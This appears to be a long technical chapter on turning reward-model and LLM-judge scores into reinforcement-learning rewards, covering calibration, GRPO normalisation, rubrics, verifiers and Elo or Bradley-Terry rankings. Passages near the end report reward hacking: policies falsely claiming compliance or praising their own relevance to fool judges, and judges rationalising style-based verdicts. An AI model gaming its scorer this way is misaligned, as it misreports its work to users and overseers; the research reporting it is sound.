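C_r(x, y) = P(r(x, y) > r(x, z)) + ½ · P(r(x, y) = r(x, z)), where z is a random response from π_ref

They call this the *calibrated reward*. If the reference model writes ten responses and a new response scores higher than seven of them and ties with one, its calibrated reward is 0.75. Adding C(x) to every score, or doubling or cubing every score, would leave the calibrated reward at 0.75 because the order stays the same.

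The calibrated reward makes prompts comparable by measuring each response relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. If ties are negligible, the reference model's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt and every reward model. A reward of 0.75 then always means that a response is better than three quarters of the reference model's responses to that prompt, and the policy's average reward is its win rate against the reference model. Beating three quarters of the responses is still a greater achievement on some prompts than on others.

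The calibrated reward is closely related to preference as reward with many references. Preference as reward averages the predicted probabilities of winning against the references, whereas the calibrated reward counts each win as 1, even if the score is higher by only 0.001.

After calibration, developers can adapt the reward to how the model will be used. For example, if a product will generate several responses and show only the best, the policy should be trained to produce an occasional excellent response rather than a good average. Balashankar and colleagues apply a second transformation to the calibrated reward to suit such procedures, and report win rates 3–8% higher than existing methods when those procedures are used. Calibration alone matched or beat those methods on the ordinary win rate.

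All this requires scored responses from the reference model for every training prompt, though the developer can produce them once in advance. Ten responses per prompt also give only a coarse scale. Once the policy's responses regularly beat all ten, they all get a reward of 1, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

GRPO removes the offset by subtracting the group's mean score, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation, which can make small and large score differences equal. For example, a group of four responses with scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.79 and 0.80 has a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.0071. A second group, with scores of 0.5, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.283. The best response in each group gets an adjusted score of 1.41, although it is only 0.01 above the mean in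 the first group and 0.4 above it in the second.

| Scores | Divided by the group's standard deviation | Not divided | Divided by the batch's standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.81, 0.79, 0.80 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, 0.01, −0.01, 0 | 0, 0.04, −0.04, 0 |
| 0.5, 0.9, 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 1.41, −1.41, 0 | 0, 0.4, −0.4, 0 | 0, 1.60, −1.60, 0 |

When scores are divided by their group's standard deviation, as is usual, a difference of a hundredth of a point can have as much influence as a difference of four tenths. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with two responses, only the sign of the difference remains.

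The division does the most damage when the scores are noisy. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus random error. If four responses are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and the division enlarges it to the size of a real difference in quality. In the paper's experiments training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bradley–Terry scores, dropping the division raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, from 48.7% to 52.6%, and the score on a creative-writing test from 61.1 to 68.1. On maths problems with rewards of 0 or 1 from a verifier, dropping the division made little difference.

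GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also undo the compression from a sigmoid. If four responses score 5, 6, 7 and 8 points above the reference, the sigmoid turns these into rewards between 0.993 and 0.9997, so differences among high scores hardly matter. GRPO then stretches them into advantages of −1.64, 0.05, 0.68 and 0.91. This may be one reason Fu and colleagues found a smaller benefit with GRPO than with PPO, although they attribute it to GRPO having no value network to destabilise.

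What does a developer lose by dropping the division? For rewards of 0 or 1, Bay and Yearick work this out exactly. If k of G responses are correct, the standard deviation is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

When GRPO divides by the standard deviation s, the size of the update is s times the difference between the average update directions for correct and incorrect responses. Without the division, it is s² times that difference. In a group of eight responses, s is 0.33 if one is correct and 0.5 if four are. An evenly split group therefore counts 1.5 times as much as a group with one correct response if GRPO divides, and 2.3 times as much if it doesn't. Dropping the division shifts training away from very hard and very easy prompts.

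The extra weight on such prompts, which researchers often call a "difficulty bias", can be useful. Using solve rates from about 216,000 maths problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that the division raises the hardest and easiest problems' share of the update from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulated training run, GRPO improved on the hardest prompts while the version without division stalled. But each simulated prompt had a single adjustable parameter, so the run doesn't show how learning on one prompt affects others in a language model.

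*GDPO* (2026) reports a more severe loss in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for the right format. Over five runs, an average of 76% of responses had the right format with the division. Without it, none did, and accuracy fell slightly, from 30.2% to 29.3%.

These results are consistent with each other if the effect of the division depends mainly on where the reward comes from. If a verifier marks one solution in eight as correct, that success is real and justifies a large update. But if a reward model's scores for four similar responses differ by a hundredth of a point, the difference may disappear with another reward model. Dropping the division therefore seems sensible for noisy scores, but risky when several rewards have different ranges, because the division also helps keep one of them from dominating.

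The table's last column shows a compromise setting, described in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, that subtracts each group's mean but divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. This preserves the difference between the two groups. But the batch's standard deviation also includes differences between prompts, so the arbitrary offset C(x) still affects the advantages. If C(x) adds 5 to the first group's scores, the standard deviation rises from 0.25 to 2.66, and the second group's advantages shrink from ±1.60 to ±0.15. Every group's advantages shrink by the same factor, so the offset changes the size of the update but not the relative weight of the prompts.

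None of these options helps if all the rewards in a group are equal. Bay and Yearick estimate that this would happen in 44% of groups of eight on the same maths problems. The trainer logs the share of such groups, so a developer can tell how much of the sampling is wasted. Pref-GRPO, a method for image generation, replaces the scores with win rates from comparisons within the group.

### Why an accurate reward model can train slowly

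Even without the division, a small spread in rewards is still a problem, because small differences in reward produce small updates. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* using the *reward variance*, the variance of rewards across the current policy's responses to a prompt. Accuracy, the usual measure of a reward model, depends only on the order of the scores, not on the gaps between them.

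Suppose a policy writes the four summer responses equally often. Scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 have a variance of 0.065. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49 put the responses in the same order, so they are equally accurate, but their variance is only 0.000125. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. The second variance is 520 times smaller, so the minimum time is about eight times longer.

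They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with a very inaccurate one is fast. The accurate model might give almost the same reward to every response the policy is likely to write, with large differences only for responses the policy never writes. The inaccurate one might rank nearly everything wrongly but give a high reward to one good response that the policy sometimes produces. The proof covers a simplified policy with a separate parameter for each response.

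To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLOO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. They used an existing reward model's scores in place of human judgement and called them the true reward. They made a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance by shrinking the gaps between true rewards without changing their order. They also trained five ordinary reward models, and put all the rewards on a common scale so that the variance didn't just reflect the choice of units.

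| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's own responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so the main advantage of a large variance was speed.

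Across these reward models, the rise in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Both figures are rough because they come from only a handful of models, including the one built to have small gaps.

Multiplying the scores by a constant greater than 1 raises their variance, but it also weakens the KL penalty, as shown above. GRPO does something similar when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores. This widens a small spread, but it also amplifies the noise in it.

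The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that clearly separates A from D but gives A and B almost the same score works well for a policy that still makes D's mistake, but helps little with one that writes only A and B. Razin and colleagues found this pattern with four public reward models and several policies. The reward model that produced the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. A developer can check for the problem before training by sampling several responses per prompt from the policy and measuring the spread of their scores. A large spread doesn't guarantee a gain in true reward, though. The least accurate of the four models had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own reward the most, but this did not lead to a higher true reward.

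## Language models and programs as scorers

A reward model trained on human choices can't score responses until people have compared thousands of them, but a language model that already follows instructions can score them right away. For example, the developer describes a good explanation of summer and asks the model how well response A fits the description. For tasks with a checkable answer, a short program can score the responses without a language model.

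### Labelling pairs or scoring responses

A language model can replace human annotators by comparing pairs of responses before reinforcement learning starts. The developer then trains a scalar reward model on its choices. Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced this approach, called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), with a reward model trained on both human and language-model comparisons. A language model can instead replace the reward model and score every response during training.

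Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) tried both in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. To label a pair, their program gives the model instructions, a text and two responses, then measures how likely the model is to write "1" or "2" next. The label is a pair of probabilities, such as 0.6 and 0.4, instead of a single winner. As with a split vote among annotators, the loss is smallest at a finite gap between the two scores, here ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

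People preferred summaries from a policy trained on these model labels to those from the starting policy 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. When the two trained policies were compared directly, each won half the time. On a test of harmless dialogue, people rated 88% of responses harmless after training on model labels and 76% after training on human labels. These results are a little surprising, because the summary reward model trained on model labels predicted held-out human choices less accurately than the one trained on human labels (74.2% against 79.3%).

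Lee and colleagues used a much smaller judge for direct scoring. The resulting policy beat the starting policy in 74% of comparisons, compared with 68% when the same judge labelled pairs for a reward model. They suggest that some of the judge's information may get lost when a reward model learns from its labels. They also suggest that the reward model goes stale, because it learned from the starting policy's responses and the policy then drifts away from them. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. A drawback of direct scoring is that the judge has to run on every response.

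### From a prompt to a score

Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, print the full template for a judge that scores one response at a time. With response C, the explanation that runs to eleven sentences, the process would go like this:

1. The program fills in the template. It names six qualities to evaluate, among them accuracy, clarity and following instructions, describes five bands of marks between 0 and 10, presents the user's prompt and response C, and ends with the required output format.
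2. The judge writes a critique between two tags. It might note that the explanation is correct and easy to follow but has eleven sentences where the prompt allows three.
3. The judge writes a mark between two more tags. The template reserves 6 to 8 for mostly good responses that, for example, miss a minor constraint, and 4 to 6 for responses with significant flaws. A mark of 6 seems fair.
4. A parser, which is a few lines of code that search for the tags, turns the text "6.0" into a number.
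5. The reward function rescales the number if necessary, for instance to 0.6.

A judge must write its critique before its score for the critique to affect the score, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. Writing the critique first improves accuracy slightly. Song and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that averaged 74.0% accuracy on two benchmarks with critiques and 71.6% when trained to write only the score. Lee and colleagues found that reasoning before answering raised agreement with human choices on summaries from 76.1% to 77.5%, but made almost no difference on dialogue when the prompt gave detailed instructions. Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly did not help, and adding eight lowered agreement on summaries from 77.4% to 69.8%.

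Long reasoning also makes it more likely that a judge will be cut off before giving a verdict. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for English and Indian languages. Limiting its replies to 4,096 tokens lowered its score on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult pairs, from 88.3 to 83.7, because some replies ended before the verdict.

### Marks, averages and probabilities

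A written mark is easy to extract but coarse. The judge may think slightly better of A than of B and still write 8 for both. Lee and colleagues' direct method recovers the difference from the probabilities of the ten possible marks:

s(x, y) = 1 · P(1 | x, y) + 2 · P(2 | x, y) + … + 10 · P(10 | x, y)

Suppose the template for response A ends with "SCORE:", and the judge gives the next token a probability of 0.16 of being 7, 0.40 of being 8 and 0.24 of being 9. The remaining 0.20 falls on tokens that aren't marks, such as a line break. Dividing by the total of 0.80 gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, so the average is

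s = 7 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.5 + 9 × 0.3 = 8.1

Lee and colleagues then rescale the average to lie between −1 and 1. If the mapping is linear, with 1 becoming −1 and 10 becoming 1, an average of 8.1 becomes (8.1 − 5.5) / 4.5 = 0.58. The table adds invented probabilities for the other responses.

| Response | Probabilities of the marks | Most likely mark | Average | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7: 0.2, 8: 0.5, 9: 0.3 | 8 | 8.1 | 0.58 |
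| B | 6: 0.1, 7: 0.4, 8: 0.5 | 8 | 7.4 | 0.42 |
| C | 5: 0.3, 6: 0.5, 7: 0.2 | 6 | 5.9 | 0.09 |
| D | 2: 0.5, 3: 0.3, 8: 0.2 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.44 |

A and B tie on the most likely mark, but their averages differ. The judge usually marks D down for its false explanation but has a one-in-five chance of missing it. If the program sampled a written mark, D would get an 8 a fifth of the time, whereas the average is always 3.5.

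The method requires access to token probabilities, which some providers of hosted models don't return. It also needs care when the tokeniser splits 10 into "1" and "0", because the probability of "1" then covers marks of both 1 and 10. It works badly with written reasoning, because once a critique has ended with "this deserves an 8", nearly all the probability is on 8 and averaging adds almost nothing. A developer who wants both written reasoning and an averaged score can sample several critiques and average their marks.

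The judge can also answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether the response is correct and suitable for a ten-year-old. The score is then P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). If the judge gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" a probability of 0.18, the score is 0.8. This estimates the chance that the response passes, not how good it is, so an adequate explanation and a brilliant one might both score 0.99.

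### Rubrics

A judge that gives a single mark has to weigh truth against clarity somewhere in its reasoning, where the developer can't set the weights. A *rubric* moves this step into the code. It lists separate criteria, the judge decides each one, and a formula combines the results. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, use a weighted sum divided by the highest possible total:

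r = (w_1 · g_1 + … + w_d · g_d) / (sum of the positive weights)

Here g_k is 1 if the response meets criterion k and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w_k is negative when the criterion describes a fault. A rubric for the summer question might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the Earth's lean as the cause | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Has at most three sentences | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
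| Uses only words a ten-year-old knows | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Says the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reward | | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Writing rubrics is a lot of work. The human-written ones that Rezaei and colleagues used had about 10 criteria per everyday prompt and 18 per expert science question. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, have a model write the rubrics instead. Their system, ReVeR, has a rubric writer and a judge, each with 4 billion parameters. The rubric writer receives only the prompt. Many earlier systems derived criteria by comparing responses, but a comparison can overlook a requirement that all the responses met or all missed.

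ReVeR distinguishes *hard rules*, which a response either meets or breaks, from *principles*, which the judge scores from 0 to 100:

r = number of hard rules met + (average principle score) / 101

Dividing by 101 keeps the second term below 1, so a perfect style score can't make up for a broken rule. Suppose the hard rules are that the explanation must be true and must stay within the sentence limit, and the only principle is clarity to a child. With clarity scores of 90, 40, 80 and 95, the rewards are 2.89 for A, 2.40 for B, 1.79 for C and 1.94 for D. D is false and C is too long, so each breaks one rule. The formula can't give truth more weight than length, so D gets the higher reward for being clearer.

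ReVeR's judge can write and run Python code, which helped in a test where the prompt asked for a response with at least 15 occurrences of the letter p. One response had 16 and the other had 13. ReVeR's judge counted them with a program and chose correctly in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, an 8-billion-parameter judge that can't run code, had the same rule in its rubric but picked the wrong response every time.

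Liu and Wang then used ReVeR's scores as GRPO rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average score on several benchmarks, which mostly test instruction following, rose from 53.9 to 56.6 with one version of the rubric writer and to 57.4 with another. Training with two competing rubric judges, which compare responses in pairs, gave averages of 55.1 and 51.8.

The better version of the rubric writer was trained further, with a reward when its rubrics led the judge to choose the preferred response in a pair. This raised accuracy on such pairs by one point but made the rubrics less like those of human experts. A rubric received no reward if the two responses tied, and graded principles can separate responses that hard rules score equally. The writer learned to replace requirements such as "write entirely in Spanish" with generic qualities such as accuracy as a result.

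### What a verifier can score

No judge is needed if code can check everything that matters. A verifier returns 1 if the response passes and 0 if it doesn't. It gives the same result every time, and persuasive wording can't affect the score. A program can't grade open-ended helpfulness, but Raj and colleagues list mathematics, multiple-choice questions and conformity to a data format among the tasks it can grade.

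A verifier also scores only what its rule covers. Raj and colleagues trained a policy for Indian languages with four kinds of verifiable reward, and it improved at mathematics and science. But none of the rewards required an answer in the language of the question. On reading-comprehension questions in Indian languages, the share of answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

With only two possible scores, ties are common. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 responses in a group get the same score is

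p^16 + (1 − p)^16

If a policy solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 answers in a group get the same pass/fail score is about 0.00003 for p = 0.5, but 0.19 for p = 0.9 and 0.72 for p = 0.98. Such groups have no advantages to learn from, so training programs often discard them. Raj and colleagues planned a mixture of 70% judge-scored and 30% verifier-scored prompts. Between 35% and 49% of the verifier groups were discarded and every judge group was kept, so the actual mixture was closer to 80:20. Choosing problems that the policy solves about half the time would have avoided most of this.

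### Training a judge

An off-the-shelf judge follows its template, but it hasn't been trained on the preferences of the people the policy should satisfy. Comparisons are the most plentiful data for this training, but they don't show what mark either response should get. Song and colleagues therefore train the judge by comparing marks across the pair. The judge writes four critiques with marks for the preferred response and, separately, four for the rejected one. A mark for the preferred response earns +1 if it is higher than the rejected response's average, and −1 otherwise. A mark for the rejected response earns +1 if it is lower than the preferred response's average.

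Suppose the preferred response gets marks of 8, 7, 6 and 5, which average 6.5, and the rejected response gets 7, 6, 6 and 5, which average 6.0. For the preferred response, the 8 and the 7 get +1, and the 6 and the 5 get −1. For the rejected response, only the 7 gets −1. GRPO then compares each critique with the other three for the same response, so the critiques that led to the 8 and the 7 for the preferred response become more likely.

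Song and colleagues also tried using the Bradley–Terry probability as the reward. That version collapsed because the reward always increased with the gap between scores, so the judge kept widening it. The simpler rule gives +1 for any win, narrow or wide. Training with that rule on about 21,000 human comparisons raised a 32-billion-parameter judge from 68.9% to 74.6% on JudgeBench.

The judge that Raj and colleagues built takes in two responses at once and returns a helpfulness score for each, plus a ranking that can't be a tie. During training, the judge earns 4 points for a correct ranking. It loses points when its scores differ from the labels, and half a point when they contradict the ranking. An unreadable verdict gets −8, lower than any readable verdict can get. In 78% of groups, all the sampled verdicts picked the same winner, so their rewards differed only because of their helpfulness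 scores. Raj and colleagues therefore subtract the group's mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation, because dividing would magnify these small differences.

The judge has 26 billion parameters and scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, where the worse response often has the more attractive style. A judge with 235 billion parameters scored 87.3. However, another language model produced most of the labels for the Indian languages, and the developers haven't tested the judge against human preferences in those languages. A policy trained with the judge gained 13.2 points on a coding benchmark and 8.8 on a test of general knowledge. But it lost 24 to 38 points on questions whose answer is a short quotation, because it had learned to put the quotation inside a sentence.

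### Errors and remedies

A judge that compares two responses may favour one position in the prompt. Lee and colleagues showed each pair to the model twice, in both orders, and counted how often it picked the same position both times. This happened in 18% of cases for their largest model, 21% for the middle one and 56% for the smallest. Random guessing would give 50%, but when the smallest model repeated a position, it picked the second one 99% of the time, so it wasn't guessing. Averaging over both orders corrects for this bias. A judge that always picks the second response then gives each response 0.5, which is uninformative instead of wrong. Scoring responses one at a time avoids the problem.

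Length is harder to deal with. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, summaries averaged 132 characters before reinforcement learning, 164 after training on model labels and 161 after training on human labels. To correct for this, they estimated how the win rate depends on the ratio of the two summaries' lengths, then used the estimate for equal lengths. The win rate fell from 71% to 59% with model labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels, so both lost more than half of their margin above 50%. Since training on human labels also made summaries longer, a better judge alone wouldn't stop the drift. Song and colleagues use a template to tell the judge not to let length affect the mark, but they don't measure whether this works.

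A response may also score higher by praising itself. Rezaei and colleagues describe policies whose responses state how relevant their advice is, which often leads the judge to mark the relevance criterion as met. Liu and Wang trained a policy with Rubric-ARM and tested it on instruction following. Of its 541 responses, 56 explicitly claimed to comply, compared with one before training, while the share that passed a strict check fell from 72.1% to 63.4%. Checking with a program protects against false claims about anything countable. For other criteria, Rezaei and colleagues update the rubric during training by having a model compare new responses with those of an earlier policy and add criteria for the differences. This improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric.

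Ties are easier to fix, by averaging several marks for each response. Song and colleagues' largest judge gave both responses the same mark in 8.2% of benchmark pairs. Averaging two marks per response reduced this to 2.3%, and averaging eight reduced it to 0.47%. With eight marks, average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 77.2% to 81.4%. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that averaging over several samples of reasoning lowered agreement with people. One likely reason is that their labels were token probabilities, which seldom tie. The single answer they compared against also used the model's most likely reasoning, while the averaged samples were more random.

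The hardest error to see is a correct verdict with a bad justification. In mathematics, faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right number, but a judge that guesses between two options is right half the time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, write that 20–30% of correct verdicts come with flawed critiques. Of the three models they name, only Gemini 2.5 Pro is in that range, at 26%, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet is at 34% and a specialised 7-billion-parameter judge is at 44%. They count a critique as flawed if it shares too few points with a human's, so a critique that gives a valid but different reason would also count as flawed.

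Song and colleagues report better results, with two other language models rating 96% of the judge's critiques factually correct and 86% relevant to the mark. But Wang and colleagues tested language models on a similar task, using 49 critiques they had labelled by hand. When asked directly whether a critique was sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 73% of the time and GPT-5 mini 49%. I would therefore not rely much on one model's positive rating of another's reasoning.

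Rewarding a judge only for picking the right winner can make its reasoning worse. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, trained a judge that writes its own criteria, decides which response does better on each, and then names a winner. Rewarding only the final choice raised accuracy on winners from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. A judge can earn this reward by picking a winner based on length or style and then filling in the criteria to match.

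Chen and colleagues added a second model that receives one criterion at a time, without the overall verdict, and rewarded the judge for agreeing with that model. Together with guidance from reference rubrics, this raised accuracy to 65.8% on criteria and 76.7% on winners. Wang and colleagues instead gave the judge extra reward when its verdict was correct and its critique made the same main points as a human's. This also improved accuracy.

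### Judges compared with scalar reward models

The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks, as reported by Chen and colleagues and by Song and colleagues.

| Scorer | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Scalar reward model | 93.8 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | Judge without special training | 86.7 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Judge without special training | 85.2 | 76.8 |
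| Song and colleagues' 32B judge | Trained, one response at a time | 87.3 | 79.6 |
| The same, averaging eight marks | Trained, one response at a time | 91.2 | 84.8 |
| J1-Qwen-32B | Trained, two responses at a time | 93.6 | 90.3 |

The scalar model leads narrowly on RewardBench and comes last by a wide margin on RM-Bench, which suggests that its scores depend more on style. The model dates from 2024, so the table is weak evidence of what newer scalar models can do.

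In a fairer test, Song and colleagues trained three 32-billion-parameter scorers from the same starting model on the same comparisons, then averaged each one's accuracy on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. The scalar Bradley–Terry model reached 71.6%, the judge that scores one response at a time reached 77.1%, and the judge that compares two responses reached 77.7%. The starting model reached 72.9% when prompted as a judge without any of this training. Much of the judges' advantage therefore seems to come from an ability to reason that the scalar model doesn't use.

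In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether a more accurate judge trains a better policy for creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter judge on Reddit users' votes on stories and treated its choices as the standard of quality. They then trained smaller judges to imitate it. Some reasoned before choosing between two stories, while others answered immediately. Finally, each judge repeatedly picked the better of two new stories while a policy learned from its choices through DPO.

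The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on a fixed set of story pairs. But the judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight settings. Their average lead across all eight was 126 points on Elo, a rating scale from chess, where such a lead usually means winning about two thirds of games. One reasoning judge also trained a better policy when its accuracy was 79.2% than after more training had raised it to 82.3%.

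This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the standard was itself a judge that answers immediately, so it may favor the same kinds of stories as similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues used a different model to compare the resulting stories, it chose those from the immediate judges in only 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. The experiment does support a narrower point, also found in Razin and colleagues' work on scalar models, that accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is a poor guide to how well a scorer will train a policy.

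### Material that is hard to judge

In most benchmark pairs, an attentive reader can tell which response is better, but with stories the choice is less clear. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, a 4-billion-parameter judge without special training agreed with the standard on only 60% of about 1,000 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Training the judge on the standard's choices raised agreement to 83%, but the standard matched the Reddit votes on only 79% of pairs.

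With fewer labels, a judge as weak as the untrained one would be hard to distinguish from random guessing. Suppose experts label 92 pairs of research proposals, and a judge agrees with them 60% of the time. Random guessing would agree with the experts between about 40% and 60% of the time in 19 out of 20 such tests.

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it would still turn such a judge's marks into full-sized advantages. Averaging more samples would reduce random variation but not correct a mistake the judge makes every time. A developer would first need enough expert labels to find out whether the judge beats guessing. If the judge's true rate of agreement with experts were 60%, the developer would need about 190 labeled pairs, roughly twice as many as in the example, for an 80% chance of detecting that it beats guessing.

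## Turning rankings of fresh responses into rewards

Some judge models can only compare responses. The one in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes in two responses to a prompt, reasons about them and picks the better one, with no option for a tie. It can decide that response A explains summer better than response B, but GRPO needs a number for each of A, B, C and D. The policy generates these responses during training, so the training program has to run the comparisons and convert the results into rewards as training runs.

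A developer could avoid this work by asking a judge for marks, but marks for responses to the same prompt tend to bunch together as the policy improves. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to plan trips and write research reports, and found that a judge's marks fell in a narrow band, for instance from 0.8 to 0.9 on a scale that ends at 1. When the judge marked the same responses several times, a response's mark changed between rounds about as much as marks differed between responses, so much of the variation GRPO would have learned from was noise. A judge that compares two travel plans directly may still be able to tell which is better.

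### Win rates over all pairs

The most direct conversion compares everything with everything:

1. The judge compares each pair of responses in the group.
2. The program counts each response's wins. A tie, if the judge allows one, counts as half a win for both.
3. The reward is the win rate, which is the number of wins divided by the number of opponents.

Suppose the judge agrees with the careful reader, so A beats B, C and D, B beats C and D, and C beats D. The win rates are 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.373, so the GRPO advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Marks of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2 gave 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. The win rates preserve the order of the marks but not the sizes of the gaps. Training now discourages C, which is correct but rambling, and discourages the false D a little less than it did with marks. Any four responses in a strict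 order get these same four advantages, whether the differences are large or trivial.

Thinking Machines, the company behind the training service Tinker, publishes a recipe of this kind. The policy generates four responses per prompt, a preference model compares all six pairs, and each response's reward depends on its fraction of wins. The preference model was trained on Anthropic's dataset of pairwise comparisons. According to Thinking Machines, it processes both responses in a single pass, unlike a scalar reward model.

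Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, used win rates to train FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. When they trained it on ordinary scores from the reward model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Training on win rates among eight images per prompt avoided this. The resulting model scored 69.46 on a test of how faithfully images follow their prompts, compared with 63.62 after training on scores and 61.30 before either kind of training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had no part in producing the rewards, evaluated the images.

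Wang and colleagues blame tightly clustered scores, whose differences GRPO magnifies when it divides by the group's standard deviation. They argue that win rates help because they spread out between 0 and 1. The wider spread can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so the advantages are equally spread either way. If the judge guesses between eight equally good images, one may still win many more comparisons than the others. The benefit must come from something else, such as a more accurate order or preventing one extreme score from dominating its group. The comparisons also came from a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, so part of the gain may be due to a better judge.

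### Elo ratings

A win rate gives the same credit for beating the best response in the group as for beating the worst. Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed for chess, give more credit for beating a highly rated opponent. In code, the conversion looks like this:

```python
rating = {r: 1000 for r in responses}
for i, j, result in matches:   # 1 if i won, 0.5 for a tie, 0 if j won
    expected = 1 / (1 + 10 ** ((rating[j] - rating[i]) / 400))
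    change = K * (result - expected)
    rating[i] += change
    rating[j] -= change
```

The constant K sets how far one match can move a rating. With K at 32, A's win over an equally rated B takes A to 1,016 and B to 984. If C then beats D, A beats C, B beats D, A beats D and B beats C, in that order, the final ratings are 1,045 for A, 1,016 for B, 984 for C and 955 for D. The GRPO advantages are 1.33, 0.47, −0.47 and −1.33, almost the same as those from win rates.

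Unlike win rates, Elo ratings depend on the order of the matches. *SciArena* (2025), which describes a platform for evaluating models on questions about scientific literature, warns of this flaw. Suppose the judge makes one mistake and prefers the short, false D to A, while the other five results stay the same. If the program plays that match last, in the order above, B finishes on 1,016 and A on 1,013. If it plays the matches in the order D–A, B–C, A–C, B–D, A–B and C–D, with the same six results, A finishes first instead, on 1,017 to B's 1,015.

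*Reward Reasoning Model* used Elo ratings as GRPO rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on questions without reference answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two benchmarks of academic knowledge and reasoning, rose steadily during training. The policy wrote eight responses to each question, and each response met four randomly chosen opponents, for a total of 32 matches. Eight responses form only 28 different pairs, so drawing opponents at random did not reduce the number of matches, and on average it would have left about five pairs unplayed. With 16 responses, the same scheme would need 64 matches, compared with 120 to play every pair.

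### Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the group

The order of the matches stops mattering if the program uses all the results at once. It can fit a Bradley–Terry model with one score per response:

1. Set every score to 0.
2. For each response, add up its predicted chances of winning its matches, σ(r_i − r_j).
3. Raise the score slightly if the response won more matches than this total, and lower it if it won fewer.
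4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predicted and actual wins agree.

An Elo update is one small step of the same kind, based on a single match. The two formulas for the chance of winning differ only in their units. Elo uses powers of 10 and divides the rating gap by 400, while Bradley–Terry uses powers of e, so a Bradley–Terry gap of 1 equals 400 / ln 10, about 174 Elo points. *The Token Games* (2026), which ranks language models by their results in puzzle duels, fits a Bradley–Terry model directly in Elo units. It fixes one model's rating at 1,000 because only differences between ratings are meaningful.

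In the four-response example, step 4 never finishes. A won all three of its matches, but a predicted chance of winning is always below 1, so A's predicted wins stay below 3 and its score keeps rising. D's score keeps falling because it lost every match and its predicted chance of winning is always above 0. Unanimous votes cause the same problem, but shared network weights normally limit the gaps between scores. Here each response has a separate score, so that limit is missing. The Elo ratings stayed finite only because the program stopped after six updates.

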